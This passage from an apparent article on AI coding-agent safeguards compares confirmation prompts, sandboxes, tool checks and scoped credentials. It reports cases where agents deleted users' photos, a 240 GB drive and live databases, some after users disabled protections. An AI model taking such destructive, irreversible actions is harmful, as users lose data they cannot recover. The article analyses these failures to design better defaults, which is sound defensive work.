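GPT-5.6-luna finished 26% of tasks with confirmation, down from 40% without it. Wang and colleagues suggest that it stopped and waited at the request, or that the simulated user declined a step that the task needed. With so few sessions, the drop on its own could be chance.

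The other four models finished a larger share of tasks with confirmation. The extra step is unlikely to have made them more productive. The two columns cover different rebuilds, so the tasks with confirmation were probably easier. If so, confirmation lowered GPT-5.6-luna's share by more than the table shows, and it may have lowered the other models' shares too. To measure the effect, the researchers would have to run the same tasks with and without confirmation.

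With checks in the tools, GPT-5.6-luna finished 57 of 120 tasks, or 48%. That comparison has the same weakness, but it doesn't suggest that such checks hindered the work. An agent using a credential with limited rights has to wait for someone only if it tries to exceed those rights.

### Should stricter settings be the default?

The argument for stricter defaults is that users bear the loss when an agent deletes their data, and many of them can't judge what full access means. Replit even sold its product to people who don't program. A default protects these users whether or not they understand it. A blocked command delays a user by minutes, while Tassos could not recover his photos and videos. OpenAI said that its model should not delete home folders even in full access mode, so it accepted some responsibility for users who had turned the protections off.

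The opposing argument is that strict settings drive people to remove them. OpenAI warned in April 2026, before the GPT-5.6 deletions, that frustrated users switch to full access. Another user in the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* had done this because Codex couldn't create files in its sandbox without running Python scripts. The user later lost about 240 GB of data from their D: drive, where free space rose from about 180 GB to 420 GB.

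A strict safeguard can prevent fewer harmful deletions than a weaker one if more users turn it off. Suppose prompts would stop 60% of harmful deletions, but half of all users turn them off, while a sandbox would stop 50% and 90% of users keep it on. If every user faces the same risk, the prompts stop 30% of harmful deletions overall and the sandbox stops 45%.

Both arguments support making the sandbox less annoying. On Windows, OpenAI rejected the existing ways of isolating programs and designed its own, with an early goal of letting users set it up without administrator rights. The Windows user would have had less reason to leave the sandbox if they had been able to create files in it normally.

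OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* states that everyday actions should be "frictionless" and riskier ones should stop for review. This is sensible for a command such as `rm -rf /Users/sam`, which a program can recognize as risky. It is harder to apply to `prisma migrate diff` or a test suite. Programmers run these all the time, and they emptied live databases only because of a setting elsewhere. OpenAI also lets users approve a type of action for the rest of a session, so a user who approves one harmless test run may also be approving a later one that reaches production.

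Strict defaults for credentials, databases and deletion avoid most of this conflict because they don't add a prompt to every command. Railway could limit each new token to a single environment unless the customer asks for more, and a hosting company can hold deleted data for two days without interrupting anyone. These defaults have drawbacks, such as extra storage and occasional errors when a token lacks a right that the work needs. But a developer runs into these a few times per project, whereas an approval prompt may appear several times an hour. Agents can then ask for approval only before steps that would destroy the last copy of something, and name the affected system in the request.
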